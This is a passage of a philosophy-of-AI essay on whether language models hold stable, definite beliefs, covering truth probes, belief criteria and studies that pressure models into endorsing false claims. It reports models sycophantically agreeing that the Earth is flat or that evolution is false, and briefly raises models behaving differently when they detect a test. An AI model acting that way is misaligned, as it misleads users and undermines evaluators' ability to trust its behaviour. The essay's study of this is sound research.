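The five conditions together make a strong case that models represent things. They are less useful for deciding which systems have beliefs, because simple machines also meet some of them. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet them to some degree, but say that language models meet them to a much higher degree.

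### Representing something without believing it

A user might ask a model for a short story in which Spain has moved its capital to Barcelona. To keep the plot consistent, the model has to represent Barcelona as the capital, but it doesn't follow that the model believes this. People also represent what they suppose for the sake of argument, what they fear and what they think other people believe. Othello-GPT never has to tell the actual board from an imagined one, but a language model constantly has to keep track of such differences.

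Some experiments have found that models represent the beliefs of characters in a story. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes probes trained on the activations of a model's attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the text to another. The probes tested whether those activations distinguish what is true in a story from what its protagonist believes. Most heads carried little information about the protagonist's belief, but for some heads a linear probe could recover both the truth and the belief. A model that represents a protagonist's mistaken belief does not thereby hold that belief itself.

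*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* reports evidence that three open models, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, use the same internal "slot" to hold a value such as "blue" whether it is what a character believes or how things really are. Transferring the slot's contents from one use to the other moved the answer 87 to 95 per cent of the way towards the transferred value. A separate mechanism selected the character's view or the real state of affairs, depending on the question. If models generally work like this, finding "blue" in the slot shows what the model is representing but not whether the model takes it to be true, which would depend on how the rest of the model uses the value.

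A representationalist needs to explain what makes a representation a belief. One answer is that beliefs are supposed to be true. Another is that beliefs have a distinctive role, which researchers could look for directly.

### Whether a model's states are supposed to be true

Hofweber and colleagues defend the first answer. They think a model trained only to predict text falls short of it, even if the model has built an accurate picture of the world. If a simple but false picture predicted the text better than the true one, the false picture would be the better one for a text predictor to have, and its falsity would not be a defect.

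This argument seems too quick to infer a thing's function from why it exists. A heart exists because it helped animals to reproduce, but its function is to pump blood. Likewise, if keeping track of where countries are helps a model to predict text, as Levinstein and Herrmann suggested, tracking them might become the function of some state inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar suggestion. Hofweber and colleagues can answer that the state's function would be to track countries only as long as this helped prediction. But evolution also favors true beliefs only when they help, and we don't conclude from this that people have no beliefs.

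Besides post-training that rewards truthful answers, Hofweber and colleagues describe two ways for a model's states to acquire truth as their standard. A camera could connect the model to its surroundings, or developers could choose the training text because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true isn't enough. So if two developers trained identical models on the same text, one choosing it for its truth and the other by chance, it might be that only the first model has beliefs. Anyone who thinks belief depends on what is going on inside a system now will find this hard to accept.

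Post-training may also reward something other than truth. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, people who rate a model's answers can reward only what they believe to be true, and they may simply prefer answers they like. A model trained to please people would be doing what it was trained to do if it agreed that the capital of Spain was Barcelona. A camera, similarly, shows only how things look. Hofweber and colleagues leave these problems open and observe that human minds raise similar ones, since perception too might connect people only to appearances. Some current post-training avoids the problem with raters by rewarding a model for solving mathematical problems with known answers or writing code that passes tests. This gives at least some of the model's states a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, though it isn't obvious that the standard extends to states about facts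 such as the capital of Spain.

The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues more broadly that if belief has a norm, such as that beliefs ought to be true, language models can't have beliefs or intentions because of the way they are built. The argument applies whether the norm is a real requirement on believers or holds only trivially or as part of the concept of belief. It doesn't apply on views that say belief has no norms. Hofweber and colleagues accept a norm of truth but reach a different conclusion, because they think a system can come under the norm through its training. The disagreement is partly about whether a norm has to come from a system's structure or can come from its history.

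One can also deny that belief has its own special norms. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, argues that people ought to believe things only for the general moral or personal reasons that apply to anything else they do. A doctor, for example, ought to have true beliefs about doses because patients will suffer otherwise. If Papineau is right, there are no special norms of belief for a model to fall outside, so the argument from norms can't show that models lack beliefs. That argument depends on a disputed view about belief in general, and even people who hold the view can allow that some models meet its requirements.

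### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask how one would recognise a state that functions as a belief. Economists can infer people's beliefs from their choices about money. Someone who would rather have a dollar if P is true than if Q is true presumably thinks P is more likely. A model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can inspect every number inside a model, change any of them and start again from the same state, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for something inside the model that distinguishes what it treats as true from what it treats as false.

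The usual tool is again a probe. A typical study goes like this:

1. The researchers collect sentences that are plainly true or false, such as "Paris is in France", and label them.
2. They run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer, often those for the last token.
3. They train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone, without access to the sentences.
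4. They test it on sentences that they held back.

A simple kind of probe is linear. It learns a list of weights w and a number b, and classifies a sentence as true when w · h + b is greater than zero, where h is the list of activations. Each h is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and training searches for a direction w in that space with true sentences towards one end and false ones towards the other. Researchers call this a truth direction.

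Finding such a direction isn't enough to show that a model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for counting an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that what the probe finds should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. A model can still have false beliefs, but testing begins where mistakes are unlikely, just as someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language would start with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training might be better philosophy, since a model trained on falsehoods could come to believe them. But reasonableness is much harder to test, and it wouldn't explain why models succeed at so many tasks.

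A probe that accurately classifies sentences as true or false might be detecting one of the many other properties that correlate with truth. Most sentences that are clearly true, for example, are also widely believed and easy to check online. Researchers can't fix this by adding controversial claims, because they wouldn't know how to label them.

Coherence means that the probe's classifications should be consistent with one another. If it classifies "Paris is in France" as true, it should classify "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should classify "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same way as "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should classify "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" as true only if it classifies both parts as true. Researchers can check coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars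 in the Milky Way is even, but a probe is incoherent if it assigns a high probability both to the number being even and to its being odd. Collin Burns and colleagues used coherence to find truth directions without labels. But coherence is also too weak by itself, because a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe can be nearly as coherent as one that tracks truth.

Uniformity means the same method of reading the model should work across subjects, such as cities, plants and numbers. If it does, researchers can use it on questions whose answers they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein admit this criterion is largely practical. A model might represent truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single kind of state that a probe could find. What counts as uniform may also change as researchers get better at reading models.

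A model uses an internal state if it relies on that state to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. Researchers could push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the truth direction and ask again. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. Testing for use is harder with beliefs than with grammar, because a belief's effect on the output depends on what the system is trying to do. For example, the same true belief can help both an honest adviser and a swindler, but lead them to say different things.

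These criteria separate belief from the fictions in the last example better than the five conditions on representation do. The story about Barcelona would fail on accuracy if a probe treated its contents as true, and the model shouldn't rely on it when someone wants to book a train. The criteria require only that the state is mostly true and that this helps to explain the model's success, not that truth is a norm.

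### What the probes have found

Early probes generalized poorly. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that their probes were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the sentences contained no negations, so they tested the probes on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method, even when the training data included other negated sentences. Some of the probes therefore did worse than guessing, which would be right about 50 per cent of the time. They had learned something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences. The method of Burns and colleagues also proved fragile.

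A probe that has learned nothing useful should do about as well as chance, so doing worse needs explaining. Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, discussed in Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), suggests an explanation. Bürger's team found two directions in the activations related to truth. One, g, separates true sentences from false ones in general. The other, n, separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated sentences. In a simplified version, a true affirmative sentence shifts the activations by g + n and a true negated one by g − n, while a false sentence of each kind shifts them by the same amount in the opposite direction.

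Affirmative sentences alone don't distinguish g from n, so a probe trained only on them may learn the direction g + n. If g and n are at right angles, the probe's score for a true affirmative sentence is (g + n) · (g + n) = |g|² + |n|², which is always positive. Its score for a true negated sentence is (g + n) · (g − n) = |g|² − |n|². If n is longer than g, this score is negative, and the probe classifies true negated sentences as false. On this explanation, the model did have a general representation of truth, g, but the early probes mixed it with n.

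Model size seems to matter too. *How well do truth probes generalise* discusses experiments on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, in which truth probes generalised better to new kinds of sentences in the larger models. The smaller models seemed to represent more superficial features of the text. The failure on negations is therefore weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable than the ones in those studies.

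In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on single attention heads and on the residual stream, the running set of activations that each layer reads and adds to. Large models did well on accuracy. On use, pushing the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' subsequent behavior. On uniformity, probes trained on varied material found truth directions consistent across topics. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads, which the title refers to.

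Mendozza and Søgaard found only "moderate" coherence across models. They tested probes on datasets not used in training, and also used probes calibrated so that, for instance, about 80 per cent of the sentences scored at 0.8 are true. Calibration makes it meaningful to compare the scores of related sentences, such as by checking whether the scores of a sentence and its negation add up to about 1. "Moderate" describes how well the results of these tests fit together, not how strongly the models believe things. Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for coherence, so the result is neither a pass nor a fail, and they note that people aren't perfectly coherent either.

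Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard theories, including minimal functionalism, an undemanding version of the view that a state is a belief because of what it does. That seems a fair reading of the results. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein could point to a failure or a gap in the evidence for every criterion. Two years later, the evidence remains clearly mixed only on coherence. But someone who thinks belief requires more than the four criteria could accept every result and still deny that models have beliefs.

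### Whether looking inside is enough

Friedman and Duede think belief does require more, and that probes are the wrong tool for finding it. They worry that researchers find the concepts they look for. Probes of Othello-GPT give very different results depending on whether they classify squares as black or white, or relative to the player whose turn it is. Probes for truth might likewise be detecting what experts believe. Friedman and Duede also think a model with several truth directions, some of which it hardly uses, would be very unlike a human mind. This second worry is less serious, since representationalism is about what a state represents and does, and puts few limits on how a system encodes it.

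Their main objection is that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance. The philosopher Michael Bratman used "acceptance" for treating something as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. A traveller who must not miss a wedding might plan as if her train will be late, although she thinks it will probably be on time. She would plan differently if she were only going shopping. What she accepts changes with how much being late would matter, while her belief should change only with the evidence. A state of acceptance could still guide her behaviour, apply to many subjects and fit with her other plans, so it might meet most of the four criteria. Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about fragmented beliefs, which guide someone in some situations and not in others. Telling these states apart requires observing what a system does across many situations.

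Friedman and Duede draw a comparison with neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, and researchers should know that birds fly before they ask what feathers do. Biologists studying how electric fish process signals found a filtering mechanism only after watching the fish hunt, because prey produce a different kind of signal from the one used in the laboratory. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin with behaviour, and to vary a model's instructions, the wording of requests, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can draw on.

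The best reply is that this is a reason to use probes in more situations, not to give them up. Friedman and Duede themselves have described an experiment in which researchers could ask a model about a train, raise the stakes without adding evidence, and see whether its internal state moves along the truth direction. Then they could add evidence and leave the stakes alone. The state would look like belief if it moved only with the evidence, and like acceptance if it moved with the stakes. The criterion of use already requires a test of behaviour, since researchers can tell whether an edit has worked only by seeing what the model does next. Herrmann and Levinstein didn't require a belief to stay the same over time, but they allowed that one might reasonably expect some stability within a conversation, and they left the criterion open until the techniques improved.

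Behavioural evidence also has gaps. A model that recommends one job applicant over another may give a good reason that had nothing to do with its choice. Observing the model in more situations might expose this, but might not if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, a possibility that Friedman and Duede mention. Millière and Buckner recommend combining careful behavioural experiments with interventions inside the model. Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods outright, but they deny that these methods provide most of the answer. This disagreement is about where to start, and it doesn't refute representationalism.

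The Madrid example shows why both kinds of evidence are needed. To find out whether a model that gives in has changed its mind or is only being agreeable, researchers could take a probe that meets the four criteria and run it before and after the user starts to insist. If the probe kept placing "Madrid is the capital of Spain" at the true end of its scale, the model was probably saying something it didn't believe. If the sentence moved towards the false end with each complaint, the model had a state that functioned in some ways like a belief but changed without evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a state that doesn't steadily guide behaviour from one prompt to the next can count as a belief, and consider instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs.

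## The argument that models lack stable and definite beliefs

The worry about instability belongs to a broader argument:

1. A belief persists when someone rewords the question or merely insists on the opposite, and it has a definite content, so that there is a fact about exactly which proposition the believer takes to be true.
2. The states of current models don't persist in this way and don't have definite content.
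3. So current models lack beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein take the worry from Shanahan and others, who noticed that a slight change to a prompt can make a model behave very differently. This matters most to interpretationists. If a travel agent sent customers to Madrid when they asked for "the capital" and to Barcelona when they asked for "the capital city", no single set of beliefs and desires would explain the bookings. Software agents can pursue a goal over many steps, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that they typically start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so their beliefs don't accumulate. Their behaviour also reflects several stages of training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, with no clear order of priority.

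The conclusion follows only if persistence and definite content are requirements on belief, not just features that beliefs usually have. The failures must also affect nearly all of a model's states, because an unstable answer about the periodic table shows only that the model lacks a belief about that topic.

### Mrs. T and definite content

The best-known example of a belief that seems to lose its content is the case of Mrs. T, in the philosopher Stephen Stich's *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983). As a young woman, Mrs. T followed politics, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her. In old age she lost her memory. When asked what had happened to McKinley, she still answered that he was assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. Most people are reluctant to say that she still believed McKinley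 was assassinated, and she seems to have lost the belief even though she could still say the sentence.

Stich uses cases like this to argue that the right description of a belief depends partly on what else the person believes. He is opposing theories that identify a belief only by its causes and effects within the mind. The state behind Mrs. T's answer might be the same one she had at thirty, even though she has lost the beliefs that surrounded it. If someone taught her again that assassinated people are dead, that state might again lead her to conclude that McKinley is dead. The example matters for probes because a probe might place "McKinley was assassinated" at the true end of its scale even in a system that could draw no conclusions from it. Researchers would also have to check related sentences, as Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of coherence requires.

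It is hard to say how many of the surrounding beliefs someone can lose before a belief stops being about the same thing. Mrs. T's memory faded gradually, and presumably her belief didn't stop being about an assassination on any particular day. In *Reply to Egan*, Stich says that on his account, attributions of content are vague, sensitive to context and relative to the observer. They depend partly on how similar the believer's outlook is to the outlook of the person describing the belief. If this is right, human beliefs don't have perfectly definite content either, and premise 1 can only require content that is definite enough for ordinary purposes.

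Current models meet that standard on familiar subjects. A model that says McKinley was assassinated will also say that he is dead, that someone killed him deliberately and that he didn't finish his term. Most people would draw the same conclusions, so it is natural to describe the model's state in the words we use for our own. On obscure subjects, a model may be more like Mrs. T, able to repeat a sentence from its training text but do little else with it. That would be a reason to deny that it has those particular beliefs.

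### A secret target that moves

The content of a belief can also be indefinite when nothing settles which of several propositions a system believes. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this with a version of Twenty Questions. They gave a model ten numbers, or ten things of various kinds, and told it to choose one secretly and keep to it. A second model then tried to identify the choice by asking yes-or-no questions.

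After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model, only in the copy, which target it had selected, so the model never saw its earlier answers to this question. They turned off random sampling where they could, so that chance wouldn't explain changes in the model's answers. Their main measure, the drift rate, is the number of times the named target changed divided by the number of turns.

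Every model tested changed its target, and most did so at least once in every game. GPT-4o named a different target after 43 per cent of turns in the number game and 23 per cent in the game where the candidates were things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its target after every turn in the number game, but after only 12 per cent of turns in the game with things. Versions of the models that reason at length before answering were not reliably steadier.

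A change of target can be invisible to the other player. For example, a model whose target is a polar bear can switch to a panda without contradicting its earlier answers that the target is an animal and not a bird. A model acting as judge found no contradictions in any of GPT-4o's games. A player could avoid contradictions without choosing a target at all, as long as at least one candidate always fitted all the answers it had given.

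One explanation is that the model has only forgotten its choice. A person can keep a number in mind while answering questions, whereas when a model writes that it has chosen a number, the text it will read on the next turn doesn't include that number. In principle the choice could survive unwritten, because the network can draw on its activations for earlier parts of the text, but the results suggest that models seldom store a choice there or seldom retrieve it. Reasoning models may write the number in their working notes, although some services remove those notes before the next turn. Luo and colleagues report that targets shift unless the selected target is in the model's context, as one would expect if memory is the problem. Forgetting a choice would not by itself show that a model lacks stable beliefs, since a person with severe amnesia who forgets a number within a minute may still believe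 that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

But a model can forget a target only if it once had one. A person who noticed that she had forgotten her number would say so, whereas the models named a target as if they had chosen it all along. They may have chosen nothing until the question in the copied conversation prompted them to choose. If so, there was no fact before then about which target the model had in mind, and premise 2 is right about this particular state.

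Luo and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, with a penalty for moving away from the target it had first named. Its drift rate fell from 37 to 14 per cent, but the judge still found contradictions in all its games. A belief about the target should lead the model both to keep naming it and to answer questions about it consistently, but the training improved only the naming.

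The game gives a model the unusual task of keeping to a choice that it made itself and never wrote down. The model's information about Spain, by contrast, is already in its weights, so a model that can't keep a secret number could still have stable beliefs about geography.

### Five basic facts under pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla's study tests facts of the second kind. They looked for core beliefs, on which many other beliefs depend and which people tend to keep even when they can't answer an objection to them. They chose five false claims: that 2 + 2 = 5, that the Earth is flat, that evolution is false, that the Moon landing was fake and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. The corresponding truths differ in how much depends on them. Someone who gave up 2 + 2 = 4 would have to give up counting and measurement, while Sokol and colleagues regard the fact that Madrid is Spain's capital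 as the least central of the five.

The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each conversation began with the false claim, which the model rejected. The researchers then pressured the model without giving any evidence about Spain, the Moon or the other subjects. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model can't really know anything, exploited its earlier concessions and criticised its way of arguing.

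The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement, for example by calling the matter fifty-fifty. They did not count it as giving way if it admitted some uncertainty while still affirming the truth, or if it discussed the false claim as a hypothesis. They ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model gave way at least once.

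Appeals to trust were enough to make all eight models from October change their positions. The models from February varied much more. Some of the smaller ones were still easily persuaded, but the strongest rejected friendship as a reason to change their position on a fact. Sokol and colleagues then used longer conversations, with up to 20 turns instead of 14, and relied more on sceptical arguments and criticism of the models' reasoning. They report that the models that had resisted then changed their positions too.

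Sokol and colleagues' published accounts of the newer models seem to conflict. In a supplement from March 2026, they report that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted on all five subjects. GPT-5.2 gave way in none of its 65 turns, while the smaller GPT-5-mini gave way on all five claims. But in the abstract from the same month, they write that the newer models still failed under pressure. In the abstract of the later version, they write that some newer models resist for longer, but that the tested commitments are "not invariantly protected".

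Both statements date from March, so no later result can have overturned the supplement. The most likely explanation is that the supplement describes the original procedure, while the main text also covers the extra pressure that followed. GPT-5.2's 65 turns average 13 per claim, which fits the shorter conversations. But this doesn't explain why the main text lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models that fully resisted appeals to trust, when the supplement contains a conversation in which it said under such pressure that evolution was false.

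In the March version, Sokol and colleagues inferred that all current models fall short of human-level cognition. But in the later version they treat the results as evidence that these five commitments are not core beliefs under the conditions of the test, and say that this doesn't establish that the models lack all core beliefs. The weaker conclusion is easier to defend, partly because the researchers never tested people with the same conversations. How well people would do matters to premise 1, because few would deny that people have beliefs.

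The way the study counts failures may also make the results look worse than they are. If a model gives way in one conversation out of five, and the runs are independent, the chance that it gives way at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The study would therefore usually record a failure for a model that held firm in 80 per cent of conversations. Sokol and colleagues say that their method shows whether a failure occurs at all and doesn't estimate how often. That is useful to a developer worried about a single bad conversation. On a dispositional view, however, belief is about what a system tends to do, so judging whether a model has a belief requires knowing how often it gives way.

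Some of this pressure probably also gave the models a reason to doubt their answers. Friendship is no reason to think that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, but an argument that one's sources are unreliable can be a reason to become less confident, even if it doesn't mention Spain. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that some of their arguments were quite reasonable, since they wanted to test whether a model would stick to a basic fact when given a seemingly good argument against it. A philosophy student who can't refute scepticism might say that she doesn't know whether the Earth is round, and still book a flight around it. Her remark would be weak evidence that she had lost the belief, and so is a similar remark from a model.

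Some of the models' concessions are ambiguous. In one conversation, GPT-5-mini agreed to set outside information aside and wrote that "for our purposes" the Earth was flat, which could be a change of belief or only acceptance in Bratman's sense. GPT-5.2 drew this distinction when it offered to reason from a flat Earth as a premise but refused to affirm it as a fact. Some other models wrote without qualification that the Earth was flat. GPT-4o then explained how horizons and sunsets would work on a flat Earth, so its concession affected its later answers as a belief would, although a storyteller could have written the same explanation.

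The study concerns core beliefs, which are a special kind of belief. People who believe that a friend lives in Germany readily give up that belief when someone tells them she has moved, but they did believe it. Even if none of the five facts is a core belief for any model, the models may believe all of them in the ordinary way. The results support premise 2 only if they show that the models' commitments were too fragile to be beliefs of any kind. That is plausible for the models that gave way after a few appeals to friendship, but much less plausible for those that held out through a dozen turns of pressure.

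### Stability by degrees

Someone can believe a claim and still give way when challenged on it. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* therefore proposes a modest standard, that a model should not give way more often on answers it is more confident in. A model that often gives way and one that rarely does can both meet this standard. A model would fail it if it gave up Madrid as the capital of Spain more readily than its guess about the capital of a country it knew little about.

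Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure something different: how well a belief holds up when a model considers it alongside the other things it takes to be true or possible. They adapt an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, on which a belief is stable if it stays probable whichever of these other propositions one supposes to be true. In their graded version, the stability of a belief P is

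γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) ÷ (number of statements x).

Here x ranges over the statements in the test, other than P, that the model doesn't disbelieve, including those on which it is undecided. Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. A score of 1 means that the probability of P stays above t given any one of these statements.

Their example is a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but hasn't ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. They give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose t is 0.6 and the model gives each of the two claims a probability of 0.9. It also believes that Madrid is in Spain and Lima is in Peru, and it is undecided about "Oslo is in Sweden".

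To find the stability of the claim about Paris, we suppose each of the other four statements in turn. None of them is relevant to Paris, so the probability stays at 0.9 and γ is 4/4, or 1. For "Oslo is in Norway", the probability also stays at 0.9 when we suppose the statements about Paris, Madrid and Lima, but it falls to, say, 0.1 when we suppose that Oslo is in Sweden. The probability stays at 0.9 in three cases out of four, so γ is 0.75. The two beliefs are equally strong on their own, but the one about Oslo is less stable.

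The example also shows that γ is partly a measure of coherence. A city can't be in both countries, so someone who gives Norway a probability of 0.9 can't coherently give Sweden more than 0.1, and would normally reject Sweden. Oslo's score is low because the things the model takes to be true or possible at one time fit together poorly. The researchers tested separately whether the belief would survive an argument.

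They estimated the probabilities with a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. Statements about invented places, for example, count as neither. To estimate the probability of P given x, they ran a sentence of the form "Given x, P" through the model and applied a similar probe. They set the threshold t to the lowest probability of truth among the statements the probe had classified as beliefs. They tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released between February 2024 and March 2025.

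Average stability in a typical model was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs and 0.74 for the meanings of words. On average, then, a belief about a city stayed above the threshold for nearly nine out of ten of the other statements. The strength of a belief accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. Beliefs that were unusually stable or fragile in one model tended to be so in others. This could reflect something about the beliefs, or it could come from the method, since all the models were tested with the same statements and the same kind of probe.

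There is another reason not to take the exact scores too seriously. Most of the statements about cities are unrelated. Learning that Surat is in India shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about Oslo, so an ideal believer would score close to 1. The shortfall must come from noise, either in the model's beliefs or in the probe's measurement of them. When Dies and colleagues estimated the conditional probabilities in another way, the scores moved much closer to 1. They therefore put more weight on the relative stability of different beliefs than on the absolute scores.

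They tested whether γ predicts behaviour by pairing beliefs that a model held about equally strongly but that differed in stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, challenged its answer three times and recorded how far the probability of its original answer moved each time. If the probability went from 0.9 to 0.7, back up to 0.8 and then down to 0.5, the average movement would be (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) ÷ 3, or 0.2. The average movement was larger for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

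The effect was usually small. The median difference in movement was between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the subject, and in 24 of the 36 combinations the margin of error included zero. Movement in either direction raised the score, so a high score doesn't mean that the model abandoned its answer. The experiment supports the modest claim that whether a model's belief holds up in conversation depends partly on how it fits with the rest of what the model represents.

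That is still a problem for premise 2, which treats models' states as unstable in general. Dies and colleagues found that stability varied, with many beliefs about cities near the top of the range and some far below. If belief requires stability, these models probably met that requirement for some propositions but not others, even though they are much weaker than current models.

### Beliefs that nothing could change

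Belief must require more than persistence, since a sentence carved in stone persists better than any belief. Helton's argument, mentioned in the first section, gives a reason to doubt premise 1. In Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, the argument has two premises. The first is that someone believes a proposition only if she ought to change her mind about it in response to strong evidence against it. The second is that she ought to do something only if she is able to. So if she can't change her mind about a proposition, she doesn't believe it.

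Some people with delusions seem to be counterexamples to the claim that beliefs must respond to evidence. A man may be certain that his neighbours are spies, and nothing will persuade him otherwise, but it is still natural to say he believes it. A defender of the argument could reply that he has the ability to revise the belief but his illness prevents him from using it. It is much harder to say this about a model whose weights stay fixed while people use it. Its developers could retrain it, but they would be making the change, not the model.

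Goldstein and Levinstein support their reply that models learn within a conversation by citing work by Xie and colleagues, who compared how GPT-2, an early model, learned from examples in its prompt with how an ideal reasoner would. The ideal reasoner works out what the examples have in common, grows more confident as it sees more of them, and uses what it has learned to answer the next question. GPT-2 behaved similarly in many respects and improved as it saw more examples. The model loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that people forget too.

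This reply may save only the beliefs that are active in a conversation, which strengthens the argument from instability. A sceptic could say that no evidence can change the states stored in a model's weights, so they seem too rigid to count as beliefs on Helton's view. The sceptic could add that almost anything can change the states active in a conversation, so these seem too unstable to count as beliefs under premise 1.

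But the weights and the context work together. When a user asks for the capital of Spain, the weights supply the answer, and the context can override it. If she pasted in a credible news report that the Spanish government had moved to Barcelona last week, a good model would take this into account when helping her plan a trip. If she merely kept repeating that the capital was Barcelona, the model should still answer Madrid. A model that did both would be as stable as premise 1 requires and as open to revision as Helton requires. It would go back to Madrid in the next conversation, as a person might after forgetting the news.

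Premise 1 should therefore require selective persistence, meaning that a belief changes in response to evidence but not to mere insistence. This is difficult because what a user says is often evidence. When she says that her flight lands on Tuesday, the model should believe her, since it usually has nothing else to go on, but it must also recognise when her word isn't enough. Sokol and colleagues tested only half of this ability, because they never gave the models good evidence against any of the five facts. A model that never changed its answers would have got a perfect score. Dies and colleagues note that a false belief that resisted all counterevidence would also be very stable by their own measure, so they don't recommend training models to score as highly as possible.

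### A stable belief behind a wish to please

The evidence for premise 2 is mostly what models say, and people don't always say what they believe. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's answers might vary between conversations because it has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and different users want to hear different things. On this view, a switch from Madrid to Barcelona is evidence that the model is lying, which it could only do if it had beliefs.

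Some of the evidence fits this well. The DeepSeek model gave in to Dutta and colleagues' pressure but then answered the same questions correctly. Sokol and colleagues describe something similar in their supplement. After Gemini 3 Pro had said that evolution was false, they demanded that it repeat this without qualification. It refused, explaining that trying to go along with the user's framework had led it to affirm something contrary to the scientific consensus. A model that had lost its belief would have had no obvious reason to return to it, since the user had offered no evidence for evolution. GPT-5-mini also recovered on several of the claims.

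However, a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because the same training that makes it agreeable could also make it produce a plausible apology. The hypothesis of a hidden belief is also hard to test. Beliefs explain behaviour only in combination with desires, so almost any pattern of answers will fit some stable belief if we can choose the desire afterwards. For example, we could say that a model believes the answer is Madrid whether it says Madrid or Barcelona, by assuming that it wants to be honest in the first case and polite in the second.

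The hypothesis that a model gives way to please the user must make predictions that could be wrong. If it is true, the model should give way much less when the user makes clear that a correct answer would please her more. It should return to the truth when she stops caring about the subject, or when a mistake would harm something she cares about more. After agreeing that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, it should still warn her if she is about to miss an appointment at a ministry in Madrid. If it lets her board the wrong train, either it has lost the belief that Madrid is the capital or its wish to agree with her is stronger than its wish to help her. A probe could help decide between these explanations.

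Even if these tests came out well, the wish to please would explain only some kinds of instability, such as a model yielding when a user insists. It can't easily explain why an answer changes when someone rewords a question neutrally, since neither wording reveals what the user would like to hear. It also doesn't explain the guessing game, in which nobody benefits when the target number changes.

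The goal itself may not be stable either. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an argument by Millière that the usual post-training methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, whereas a person might weigh conflicting values against each other. If so, a model may aim to please the user in one conversation and put accuracy first in the next, and it would lack the stable goal that was supposed to explain its unstable answers. The strongest models from February 2026 wouldn't agree with a false claim for the sake of friendship, so they can't be aiming only to please the user.

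Sokol and colleagues tested how deep this resistance goes by instructing GPT-5.2 to have a friendly personality and then challenging it about the Moon landing. After a long exchange, it withdrew its claim that the landing had happened and said that, if it had to put a number on it, it would say 50 per cent. They conclude that its earlier firmness was only a way of arguing, because people with real core beliefs keep them when their manner changes. However, the test covered only one topic and one model. GPT-5.2 had presumably also given way under enough pressure without the friendly personality, since they report in the main text that all the resistant models did, so it isn't clear how much the personality contributed.

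The inference also assumes that the friendly GPT-5.2 and the ordinary one are the same believer. If they are, its view of the Moon landing depended on an instruction about its manner, which is the kind of instability that premise 2 describes. But Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that each session with a model produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. In that case, two agents disagreed and neither had to change its mind.

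## Which thing would hold the beliefs

Whether GPT-5.2 contradicted itself about the Moon landing depends on what the name refers to. A company may run one model in a huge number of conversations at once, and a single conversation may involve several computers and personas.

There are three main candidates for the believer. The model is the trained network with its fixed weights. An instance is a model together with the text of one conversation or task. A character is a persona that a model presents, such as a helpful assistant, and it may recur across conversations.

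### What would count as a contradiction

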